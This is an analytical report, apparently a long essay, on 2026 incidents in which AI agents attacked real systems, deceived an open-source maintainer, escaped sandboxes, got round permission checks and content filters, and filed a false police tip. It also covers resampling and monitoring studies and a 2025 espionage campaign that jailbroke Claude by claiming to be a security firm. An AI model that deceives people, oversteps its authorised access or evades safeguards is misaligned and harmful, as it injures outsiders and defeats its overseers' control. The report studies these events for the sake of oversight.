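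That claim now looks a little too strong. AISI made it in early August, before Wijk and colleagues reported that an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under an innocent description. Any reviewer of that change would probably have been an employee. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published in Anthropic's tests also depended on somebody installing it without knowing what it was. But in both cases the agent disguised code, and did not write to people under false names or argue with them once they became suspicious.

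### An old technique

Attackers have long lied to people because it is often easier than getting past technical defenses. Open-source maintainers already know the method that Mythos 5 used. In 2024, programmers discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the trust of its maintainer, while other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed the maintainer to accept help.

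Software has deceived people before. The ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 spread through an email attachment disguised as a love letter and reached millions of computers. Deception by a program is therefore not enough to make a new category of risk.

This is a strong argument for the people being attacked. The maintainer needed the same defence against Mythos 5 as against Jia Tan, which was to read the code and ignore the pressure. AISI similarly advises organisations to be careful about outside code. An agent might make such attempts easier and more frequent, but this attempt was clumsy, and people exposed it within a day or two.

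The argument is weaker about where the harm came from. A person wrote the love letter in the ILOVEYOU worm, and every copy carried the same lie. A person or group created Jia Tan to get into other people's systems. At AISI, people chose the exercise and left internet access open, but the agent decided to deceive, chose whom to deceive and wrote the lies. It changed its story when somebody objected. No earlier program is known to have done this to real people without an instruction to deceive.

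The agent was not told to deceive anyone, but AISI had asked it for an attack. Professional testers use social engineering when a client permits it, and a model trained on text about hacking will have encountered the technique. It was a standard choice for the task, but nobody had asked the agent to use it on people outside the exercise.

Deception also makes an agent harder to contain. Mythos 5 got round some of GitHub's restrictions, but its plan mainly required opening an account, posting a comment and sending an email, which most internet users can do. AISI can block these actions in a test, and AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. A company that uses an agent to answer its customers has to let it write to people. The company can require a person to approve each message, but that would take up much of the time the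 agent was supposed to save, and the person would also have to notice when a message was untrue.

The closest human comparison is probably an overzealous security tester who tricks strangers to get a result. An employer would treat that as misconduct by the tester and poor supervision, not an equipment fault. The comparison fits the UK incident better than a software fault does, though an employer can usually ask the tester whether he knew the strangers were real.

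## Did the models know their targets were real?

Anthropic and AISI could return a model to the moment before an attack, change its input and see whether it attacked again. An employer who questions a human tester gets only that person's account of a single event.

The answer affects what needs fixing. If Mythos 5 believed the maintainer was a character in the exercise, the attack happened mostly because the test mixed a fictional network with the open internet, which favours the security-failure view. A clearer prompt and cutting the test off from the internet would then prevent a repeat, and a company that used the model for ordinary work, which involves no staged scenarios, would have little to worry about. If the model would have attacked a real person anyway, it might do the same in any job where it got stuck, which favours the other two views.

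The evidence that the models knew their targets were real is stronger for OpenAI's agents, which wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway. The Claude models' records are harder to interpret. Two of the four models in Anthropic's incidents repeatedly wrote that the internet they were using was fake.

### The account Anthropic withdrew

In July, Anthropic said its models appeared to have attacked real systems because the models thought the systems were part of a simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated this explanation and described Mythos 5 as uploading its malicious package "believing it was part of a simulation". Axios reported in August that AISI had left the question open for its own incident.

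Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) withdrew the July account. Anthropic now says it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It now thinks the models' reasoning leaned towards calling the internet simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real, which is a weaker claim than saying the models knew it was real. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning.

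To reach this view, the researchers used resampling: they re-ran a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often after editing the evidence before that point. They also stopped recorded runs partway to ask the model questions, and examined activity inside the model. All these methods have weaknesses. For example, the wording of a question changed the answers, and a resampled model may simply continue the misconduct already in its record. The researchers sometimes disagreed about what the results meant, and even about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

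### The same evidence in isolation

Mythos 5 repeatedly encountered signs that it was on the real internet. It wrote that the package registry's defences against bots seemed real. In its next step, it wrote that uploading malware to the real registry would be an actual attack and not acceptable, but then that it was fairly confident the registry was simulated. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

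Anthropic showed the result of each command from that run, on its own, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly read the evidence that way only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. It described the results as part of the simulation 72% of the time and ignored the question of whether the system was real the rest of the time.

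The gap probably overstates the bias. The original model had started in a simulated environment and had read a prompt that said there was no internet access. The fresh copies had not read that prompt, so the original model had more reason to think its targets were simulated.

But the prompt does not explain why the model's answers changed during the run, because the prompt stayed the same throughout. Anthropic paused the recording at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the malicious package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of its answers. About 180 actions later the figure was around 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the package, even though the model had by then seen much more evidence that the internet was real.

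The individual figures vary. In a separate experiment at about the stage where the model chose its plan, the model acknowledged possible real-world impact in only 10% of replays with unedited evidence. The rate also jumped to about 40% late in the run, just after the model condensed its notes to save space. Still, the long decline is hard to explain as a response to the evidence.

Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note that its operators would not read. It did so 27% of the time, compared with 13% under ordinary questioning. Anthropic calls the effect small, but it is a reason to doubt that the model's ordinary answers were complete.

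### Doubts that changed nothing

The resampling experiments tested whether clearer evidence would change what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic restarted the run just before the model settled on the malicious package and edited the preceding results to look more real or more fake, for instance by changing the security certificates. When the evidence suggested the target was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, whichever version it saw. In one replay, it wrote that it might be looking at the real index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

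Questioning the model about the contradiction did not help much. In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. The questioner asked why it was going ahead when it had said it would not take this step against a real target. The model replied that the 5% had been a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%. In 56% of all the cases where it admitted some chance of harm, it retreated to saying that the environment was certainly simulated. In 7%, it stopped or scaled back its actions.

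Most clients would expect a human tester who saw even a one-in-twenty chance of attacking a stranger to stop and check. Mythos 5 had some doubt about whether its surroundings were real but never systematically tested them. It also did things that hardly belong in a hacking exercise, such as searching for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. So Anthropic's charge of recklessness does not depend on exactly what the model believed.

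Mythos 5 did behave differently when the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. It never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. This counts against the idea that the model would knowingly attack anyone, but it is only modestly reassuring because an agent on the open internet seldom gets a message like that.

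Instructions also became less effective as the model kept working. In replays, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one more turn since the reminder, and in 40% when it had taken three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model continued its course of action largely because it had already started, and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

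### Signs inside the model

Anthropic examined a model's internal activity for evidence of what it believed, though this may not settle the question. One tool translates the activity into a paragraph of ordinary language, and another measures how closely it resembles the activity that normally comes before a given word.

Mythos 5 had explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the first tool produced a description indicating that the environment was real, although the model had written nothing like that nearby. The second tool detected activity associated with words such as "perhaps" slightly more often when the model was calling the environment simulated (11.6% of positions in the text) than in comparable passages (8.2%).

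These results are weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down. The translation tool can invent things, and some of its descriptions may reflect only the text the model was writing. For example, it described a few of the model's answers as building a justification for continuing, but in those answers the model was writing out an argument that its situation was simulated. Anthropic considers the results inconclusive on their own.

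### A model that checked and a model that knew

The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth went wrong in different ways:

| | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it wrote about its target | Simulated | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Evidence it read as real during the run | 1% | 31% | No figure given |
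| Evidence a fresh copy read as real | 79% | 66% | No figure given |
| What stopped the attack in every replay | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | A sentence in its own reasoning saying that the target was real | An operator's note prohibiting access |

The figures for the research model cover only the period when it was debating whether the internet was real, so they are not directly comparable with those for Mythos 5.

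Unlike Mythos 5, the research model investigated whether its targets were real. It spent roughly 50,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) testing its surroundings, and found genuine security certificates but also replies that seemed to arrive implausibly fast. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. When shown only unmistakable evidence that its targets were real, it never attacked them, but it always looked for others that might be simulated.

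In July, Anthropic had found it reassuring that this model stopped when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed the run from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, which suggests the original stop was lucky. If the chance of stopping were the same and independent for every further ten actions, the model would have stopped within 200 actions about two times in three. Anthropic does not know whether the chances were independent, and says that if they were not, the model could have continued indefinitely.

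Allowing the model to stop made more difference. Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model then gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its assigned target had disappeared. Under the original instructions, a model with a strong tendency to try to finish had no accepted way of stopping, so it is hard to separate the fault in the test from the fault in the model.

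Opus 4.7, by contrast, said in 89% of its answers to follow-up questions that the company it was attacking was a real business. But it also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation, and tended to guess that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. Adding a registration record that showed the business was several years old hardly changed its behaviour. It accessed the target in about 67% of replays with the record, compared with 69% without it. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, mostly read-only access, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

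Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real and attacked it, but respected a refusal when it saw one. Its failure was that it almost never considered whether it had permission; its reasoning raised the question 1.5% of the time in Anthropic's replays. When the researchers asked exactly who had authorised the attack, it answered every time that it had no permission.

The choice between an honest mistake and a willingness to attack regardless is therefore too simple. Opus 4.7 understood the facts correctly but was wrong about whether it had permission. The early version of Opus 4.6 in the January incident was similar in one respect, since it never called its surroundings simulated but almost always treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. Anthropic has not examined that run as closely.

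### Notes that said the maintainer was real

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so its incident did not depend on a hidden connection. Even so, Mythos 5 called the people it was deceiving "personas".

Järviniemi and colleagues tested how much evidence it would take to change the model's behavior. On long tasks, an agent runs out of room for its full history, so it periodically condenses its work into notes and continues from those. The researchers took the notes from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code change. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then added as many as 16 clarifications. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. The model then had 50 turns to continue from the edited notes. A separate program simulated the results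 of its actions, so nothing reached the outside world.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs when its notes contained 16 clarifications. The researchers then added a section saying that the maintainer was out of scope and that the model must not attack. The model still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Continuing could mean completing, attempting or preparing for a harmful action.

The team also gave Mythos 5 the same notes and asked it directly about the attack. After about four clarifications, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its answers became more accurate with more clarifications, but its rate of attack stayed the same.

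Anthropic had stopped the PyPI upload with a single line, which seems to conflict with this result. Timing may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line at the end of what the model had just read, before the model had committed to the plan, whereas AISI put its clarifications in a long set of notes after the model had begun the attack. The notes also still listed continuing the attack as a next step, which contradicted the clarifications. The AISI team acknowledges that operators more often set scope limits in the prompt. The clarifications might have worked better there.

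Those are reasons for caution about the 25 out of 25 result. They are a weaker excuse for the three runs with a direct prohibition, because an agent that notices a plan contradicts an order not to attack somebody should follow the order.

### Bad reasons for a convenient conclusion

AISI also examined how Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was fake. The researchers listed 15 types of argument that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared in the models' answers. The most common, in 90% of answers, was based on a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers do. In 34%, the model argued that the exercise must have a solution, so its chosen route must be the intended one. In 17%, it argued that responsible organisers would never send anyone to attack a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. In 12%, it treated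 the date, 2026, as a sign of an invented world, although the year was in fact 2026.

Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. It also called the maintainer simulated more often as the attack went on. An AI classifier reviewed what the model had learned in the meantime and found that the new evidence weighed against a link with the exercise in 18 of 25 runs and supported a link in only one.

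Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", which is close to what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. They think the motive was probably to finish the task, but say this is difficult to establish. If so, a sincere belief is not much of an excuse. A model that comes to believe people are fake because the belief lets it continue could reach a similarly convenient belief in a setting with no simulation, such as that a customer would not mind or that a manager must have approved.

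### What other models said and did

Six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. These were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on which question AISI asked. When it asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

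A model's correct answer when asked does not show that the copy carrying out the attack knew it was doing harm and did not care, because that copy may never have considered the harm. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with attacks contained some explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. AISI suggests that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but it lacked the information about training needed to test this.

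It makes little difference to an outsider harmed by a model whether the model ignored the harm or failed to think about it. The difference matters more to developers, who might improve the behavior of a model that fails to think about harm by making it stop and consider. AISI tried something similar by telling models to investigate whether the maintainer was real and report back. In every run, Mythos 5 said the maintainer was simulated, while the other models often concluded that the maintainer was real.

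Some of these models, such as GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1, almost never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's 100 simulated challenges. In the replay, though, they were given notes from an attack already under way. The two experiments also used different measures, since the replay counted preparing an attack as continuing it. Even so, a model that rarely begins an attack may be more willing to continue one it finds in its own notes.

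### Why newer models attacked less

Mythos 5 did severe harm in about 80% of runs of Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. No model wrote that both the systems and the people were real in a run where it did severe harm. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the systems were real but described the people as bots or actors.

Anthropic credits its changes to training for much of the improvement. When it put other models into the original Mythos 5 record, Mythos 5.1 was the most likely to recognise that the systems were real, which suggests better judgement as well as more caution. But the improvement was uneven. In the record of the research model's attack, Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the attack began.

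XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether later models did better because of training or because they were aware of being evaluated. AISI is less sure that training explains the improvement, because the newer Claude models were more suspicious that they were in an alignment test. Even Mythos 5, which rarely raised that suspicion while working, correctly identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards.

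Awareness of a test can bias the results in either direction. A model that thinks it is in a simulated hacking exercise may attack more freely because it expects to hurt nobody, which would make the measured rate of attacks too high. The rate would be too low if the model held back because it thought somebody was checking its alignment.

Both explanations could be partly right. Anthropic compared two versions of Mythos 5 trained from the same starting point, and the version trained on more alignment tasks showed less biased reasoning. This is fairly good evidence that training helps, but the extra training might also have made that version better at spotting tests. In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and reported that it was less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Controlled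 tests alone cannot show which explanation is right.

The trend at OpenAI was the opposite. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than the two earlier OpenAI models. Astra usually wrote, correctly, that its results were fabricated. Yet in 99% of the runs where it attacked, it also reasoned about possible real-world harm. AISI left Astra out of the main comparison of replays because it was so aware of the simulation.

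### The replays are simulations too

None of these experiments could put a real person at risk, so every replay was a simulation. When a model in a replay writes that the maintainer is not really there, it is correct. AISI's added notes about the live internet were false in the replay, so a model that distrusted them was in a sense reasoning well. Anthropic faces the same problem with its simulated incidents, because it cannot rule out that flaws in the staging revealed that they were simulated.

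This limits how much anyone can read into the exact rates, but there are two reasons not to dismiss the findings. First, Mythos 5 considered whether the results of its actions were simulated in only 9% of the AISI replays examined for this, so it does not seem to have recognized most of them as simulations. Second, the original runs took place on the real internet. The evidence that fresh copies judged to be 79% real was recorded there, and the model's acknowledgement of harm declined over the course of its run there.

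Models also mention simulations when they aren't in one. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its model showed signs of this in 0.76% of internal traffic. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model says it is in a simulation. That seems sensible, because in the July incidents the same statement came before attacks on real people.

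Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models, and AISI, which ran one of the tests. Anthropic has published the full record of the Mythos 5 run so that others can check its analysis. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to its staff and to records beyond the period of the incidents. AISI is also sharing its records with METR. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings on either set of incidents.

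## Does it happen in ordinary work?

In September, Anthropic wrote that the behaviour behind its incidents was "unlikely to arise in ordinary use", where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Most of the serious cases of 2026 came from hacking exercises that testers ran with the usual filters off, which is very different from asking an agent to look up a document or back up some files. If the behaviour occurs only in such tests, it is mainly a problem for the few organisations that run them, but if it also occurs in office work, every company with an agent on its network has to plan for it.

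The gym booking is the best-known case from everyday use, and it rests on one man's account. Most of the other evidence comes from simulated offices and from developers' searches of their own records.

### Routine jobs at a simulated company

Irregular's March 2026 report, *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, describes experiments set at a fictional firm called MegaCorp. Irregular, which built the misconfigured tests for Anthropic and Meta, set up a network with real servers and applications and gave agents three jobs: looking things up in an internal wiki, storing files on a backup server, and writing social media posts from technical documents.

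The wiki job used two agents. A lead agent planned the research and passed requests to an analyst agent, which could run code and log in to the wiki as an ordinary user. A user asked when the chief executive would step down and who would take over, and said the answer was only in an upcoming shareholder report. Only administrators were allowed to open that report on the wiki. The analyst got an "access denied" message, apologised and told the lead agent that it could not get the document.

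A human assistant would probably have passed that answer on. But Irregular had told the lead agent "Do not take no for an answer!" and instructed it to have its analysts work creatively around obstacles. In several runs, the lead agent sent the analyst back with increasingly extreme demands. It claimed the board was furious, though neither the user nor Irregular had mentioned the board, and ordered the analyst to exploit any vulnerability it could find. The analyst then found a flaw in the wiki software, gave itself administrator access and returned the restricted information to the user.

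On the backup server, a user asked the agent to download a file that was in fact malware, and the antivirus software blocked the download. The agent was likely to stop there, but in one run that Irregular describes in detail, it tried to turn off the protection and lacked permission. It then came across an administrator password in an unrelated file, used it to disable the protection and finished the download.

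In the social media job, one agent wrote posts and another reviewed them. A user demanded a post containing login details from a technical document, falsely claiming that management had approved it and that the company would otherwise lose money. The reviewer usually refused, but the writer sometimes persuaded it by arguing that the decision belonged to someone more senior. A filter that scans outgoing posts for passwords then blocked the post, and in some runs the two agents disguised the password until the filter missed it.

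### How far to trust the experiments

The web summary of Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* says that the attacks occurred in "a meaningful fraction of runs" and that no adversarial prompting was involved. But the full report gives no rates or number of runs, and it describes the models only as publicly available ones from leading developers. In the social media job, the agents refused to post the password in most runs.

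In two of the three jobs, the user was an attacker who asked only for a download or a post. The agents chose on their own to defeat the security software, but the user meant harm from the start, so these two jobs are partly misuse. The wiki job is the only one in which agents hacked a system for a user with no stated bad intent.

None of the agents' instructions mentioned security. Irregular says the instructions' tone follows standard practice, because developers find that agents complete more tasks when told to be creative and persistent. That is plausible for "be creative", but an order never to take no for an answer is stronger, especially when given to an agent whose job is to put pressure on another agent. The report includes no comparison with milder instructions, so we cannot tell from it how much of the behaviour came from the wording.

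The report also says that MegaCorp "did everything right" by conventional standards. But the backup agent could read a file containing an administrator's password, which Irregular calls a common bad practice, and the wiki's published code contained a secret that should not have been there. A supporter of the security-failure view could fairly say that the agents found ordinary mistakes. Such mistakes weaken the claim that good conventional security was not enough, but they also make the experiments more realistic, because real networks are full of them.

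Irregular is paid to test AI systems, so it gains if companies believe that older security products cannot cope with agents. It published the report four months before anyone disclosed the incidents in its own tests, so the report was probably not meant to excuse them. The report also includes the agents' instructions and long extracts from their conversations. These are good evidence that agents can turn to hacking during a routine job, but almost no evidence of how often they do. The study of coding agents by Qu and colleagues is a better guide to frequency because it names the products and gives rates, though it also counted actions such as deleting the wrong file as overstepping.

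Irregular cites two cases from outside its laboratory. In February 2026, a coding agent trying to stop a web server could not get past a login check, so it found another way to take full control of the machine. This case comes from a Reddit post and is hard to verify. In the other case, a model collected login tokens from its environment, including one it had identified as another user's. This case comes from an Anthropic system card and is more credible, since Anthropic had little reason to invent a fault in its own product.

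### Anthropic's October review

On 9 October, Anthropic published a further set of cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- Claude got past a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
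- Claude got round the limits of the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company did not name the organisations, partly at their request, and withheld details that might expose weaknesses in their systems.

These cases matter here because of the work the agents were doing. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, says they had been given problems that involved searching online. That is much closer to office work than a hacking exercise is. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it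 cannot complete a task as given. The analyst agent at MegaCorp did the same, as did the OpenAI agent that attacked a package store in May for a spreadsheet task.

Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were "significantly less severe" than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. That is easy to accept for an agent that got around the limits of its own web tool. But another agent exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, and most security staff would call that an intrusion, so Anthropic's assessment of that case is harder to accept without more detail. The July break-ins also used basic techniques, and were worse mainly because of what the models did afterwards, such as copying users' data and deleting an account.

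The cases come from Anthropic's evaluations and internal use, so they involve fairly ordinary tasks but don't show what happens with ordinary customers. Сизов reports that Anthropic still considers its alignment training insufficient for skills such as searching the web and operating a computer. The company has also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can control its agents. Customers' agents use these same skills, and many of their tasks require internet access.

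### A false tip about a murder

In the case with the most public detail, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. On 18 July, the model filled in the site's form, which did not involve a break-in, and indicated that it might have information about a murder listed there.

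Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Until then, 81 days after the event, the police had not known about it. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. Their statement, quoted by Fortune, pointed out that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators".

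Persistence does not explain this case well, because no account of the case mentions an obstacle. Whoever designed the assignment told the model to find something to do on a page and do it, and filling in a form was an obvious choice. They also sent it to random pages on the live internet, apparently without ruling out forms that real people read. The security-failure view therefore explains much of this case. But we would expect a person with the same assignment to realise that they shouldn't practise on a murder inquiry's form.

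The tip provides little evidence about whether agents hack during everyday work, but it does show that an agent can interfere with strangers' affairs during a harmless-sounding task, without using any technical skill. Fortune reports that, in a separate case, a Claude model submitted forms to a government website "instead of stopping before submission". The model apparently had a clear stopping point.

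### Cases at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of concerning behaviour by its models, all from training or evaluation. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI flags new incidents of ‘concerning’ behavior*, describes one that could have happened in ordinary office work. An agent worked out an answer by running code, then put a file online without the user's permission so that it could cite a web page as its source. If the file had contained a client's confidential figures, this would have been a data leak.

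Сизов adds that OpenAI agents looking for information worked together to break into websites, including some run by the Australian government. The account is second-hand and gives no figures. If it is right, OpenAI's agents have broken into outside systems as a group at least once besides the July attack, and a search for information was enough to lead them to do it.

These cases show that an agent can, without being told to hack, do something its operators would forbid. They are weaker evidence about finished products, because a model in training may be trying out behavior that later training removes.

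### One run in 23,500

In its July search, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude broke into somebody's system. This seems to give a base rate of about one intrusion per 23,500 runs.

But that total counts runs in which Claude could have got online, and Anthropic has not said how many had an open connection. The chance of an intrusion when a connection is open is six divided by that unknown number. The table shows how much the chance varies with that number. The first three rows use invented numbers.

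| Runs with an open connection | Chance of an intrusion in such a run |
|---|---|
| 60 | 1 in 10 |
| 600 | 1 in 100 |
| 6,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 141,006 (every run reviewed) | 1 in 23,501 |

So one in 23,500 is the lowest rate that fits the six known cases. The true rate for runs with a way out could be far higher. The January incident cannot simply be counted as a seventh, because it came from transcripts that the July search had missed, and Anthropic has not said how many there were.

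In the UK AI Security Institute's test, where every agent had internet access, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. That is about 8%, or roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's figure of one in 23,500. The two numbers do not measure the same thing, because the institute counted some acts that were milder than a break-in and its tasks were unusually hard. Even so, a gap that large is a good reason not to treat Anthropic's figure as the risk from an agent with internet access.

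Four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company, so the six were not all separate accidents. Without the shared name, the count might have been two, or one run in about 70,500.

These figures can't be applied to office work because they all come from hacking exercises. Office agents are often given internet access, which raises the risk. But nobody has asked them to attack anything, and the developer's safeguards are normally on, both of which lower it. Nobody has published the numbers needed to tell which effect is larger.

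### A search of 481 million transcripts

After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of records to the total since July, most with no sign of internet access, so the almost 3,000-fold drop in the rate does not mean Claude had become that much safer. The rate depends on what a company chooses to count, so readers can conclude very little from the rate alone.

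The wider search covered training environments, the logs of agents that work for other agents, and many evaluations that had nothing to do with hacking. It found only four incidents, all in hacking exercises. If Claude regularly broke into companies during other kinds of work, the search should have found more. That result is the best evidence for Anthropic's statement about ordinary use, but the material Anthropic lists does not include customers' own sessions with Claude.

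The reviewer may also have missed some cases. Anthropic tested a separate set of monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. The large search did find that incident, but a less dramatic case with equally confident reasoning would be easier to miss.

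The phrase "similar or worse severity" also excludes a lot. In August, Anthropic had said that automated monitors found models taking advantage of badly configured sandboxes, but no resulting compromise of outside systems. The cases on real websites became public in October. Сизов reports that the company found them during a review that had begun in July. The earlier statements may still have been correct, since agents doing web searches presumably had internet access already and did not need to escape from anything, and Anthropic ranks what they did as less serious. But someone who read only the August and September statements could easily have concluded that Claude had not affected outsiders except in hacking exercises.

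### Agents in everyday use

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in routine monitoring the model got round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. It transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%, or one in 500,000.

These rates are per completion, and a completion may be only one response in a long job, so the rate per job could be higher. If an agent needed 50 responses to finish a job, and each had an independent 0.01% chance of getting round a restriction, about one job in 200 would include a workaround. The real rate could be much lower, because Anthropic gives only an upper limit, and many of the restrictions may have been trivial. A company whose agents do thousands of jobs a week would still want to know which workarounds involved restrictions that mattered.

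Collections of public incidents show that agents do exceed their instructions in real use, as do the 44 real cases behind *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. But these collections cannot show how often this happens, because they do not record how many jobs agents finished without trouble. The AI Incident Database depends on people submitting reports, which are mostly press articles, and the OECD's monitor uses software to find and describe incidents in the news. Their totals would therefore rise if journalists became more interested in the subject, even if agents behaved as before.

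Public registers also miss incidents that nobody notices. No register could have listed the Philadelphia tip between 18 July and 7 October, because the police did not know about it. Two of the companies that Claude broke into had not noticed the break-ins. The gym case became public because the user chose to write about it.

Anthropic's statement that break-ins as serious as those of July are unlikely in ordinary use is reasonable, since no known case from everyday work comes close. But the statement is too reassuring about smaller violations. Claude got past access restrictions while doing web searches, and the gym agent cancelled a stranger's place in a pilates class. When an agent gets past a paywall or a permission check without saying so, the user usually receives the finished job and has little reason to look at how the agent did it.

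## How it differs from deliberate misuse, and whether the defences differ

When Hugging Face found agents in its network in July, it assumed that someone hostile had sent them. That was reasonable, because an agent that breaks in leaves much the same traces whether or not anyone intended the break-in, and in the best-known earlier case of agents breaking into companies, spies had sent them.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

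In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected people using Claude Code, its agent for programmers, to attack other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group got into a handful of its roughly 30 targets, which included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

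People chose the targets and entered them into a program the group had built, which split each attack into small jobs for several copies of Claude. The copies looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates from the speed and volume of requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of this tactical work.

People also decided when an attack could go further, approving the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen credentials to get deeper into a network, and the final choice of what to take. These reviews were short. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours on a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes checking the results and choosing what to keep.

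In those examples the operators put in only about 3% to 5% of the total time, not counting the work of building the program. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had built the program and that this was the hardest part of the system. He estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI.

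Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the operators falsely told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Each small job also looked harmless on its own. This worked until the sustained activity exposed the group. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

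The operators had to check Claude's results because it sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Ten months later, OpenAI's agents took over parts of Hugging Face's network with nobody checking their results, so the obstacle had become much smaller.

### What the critics doubted

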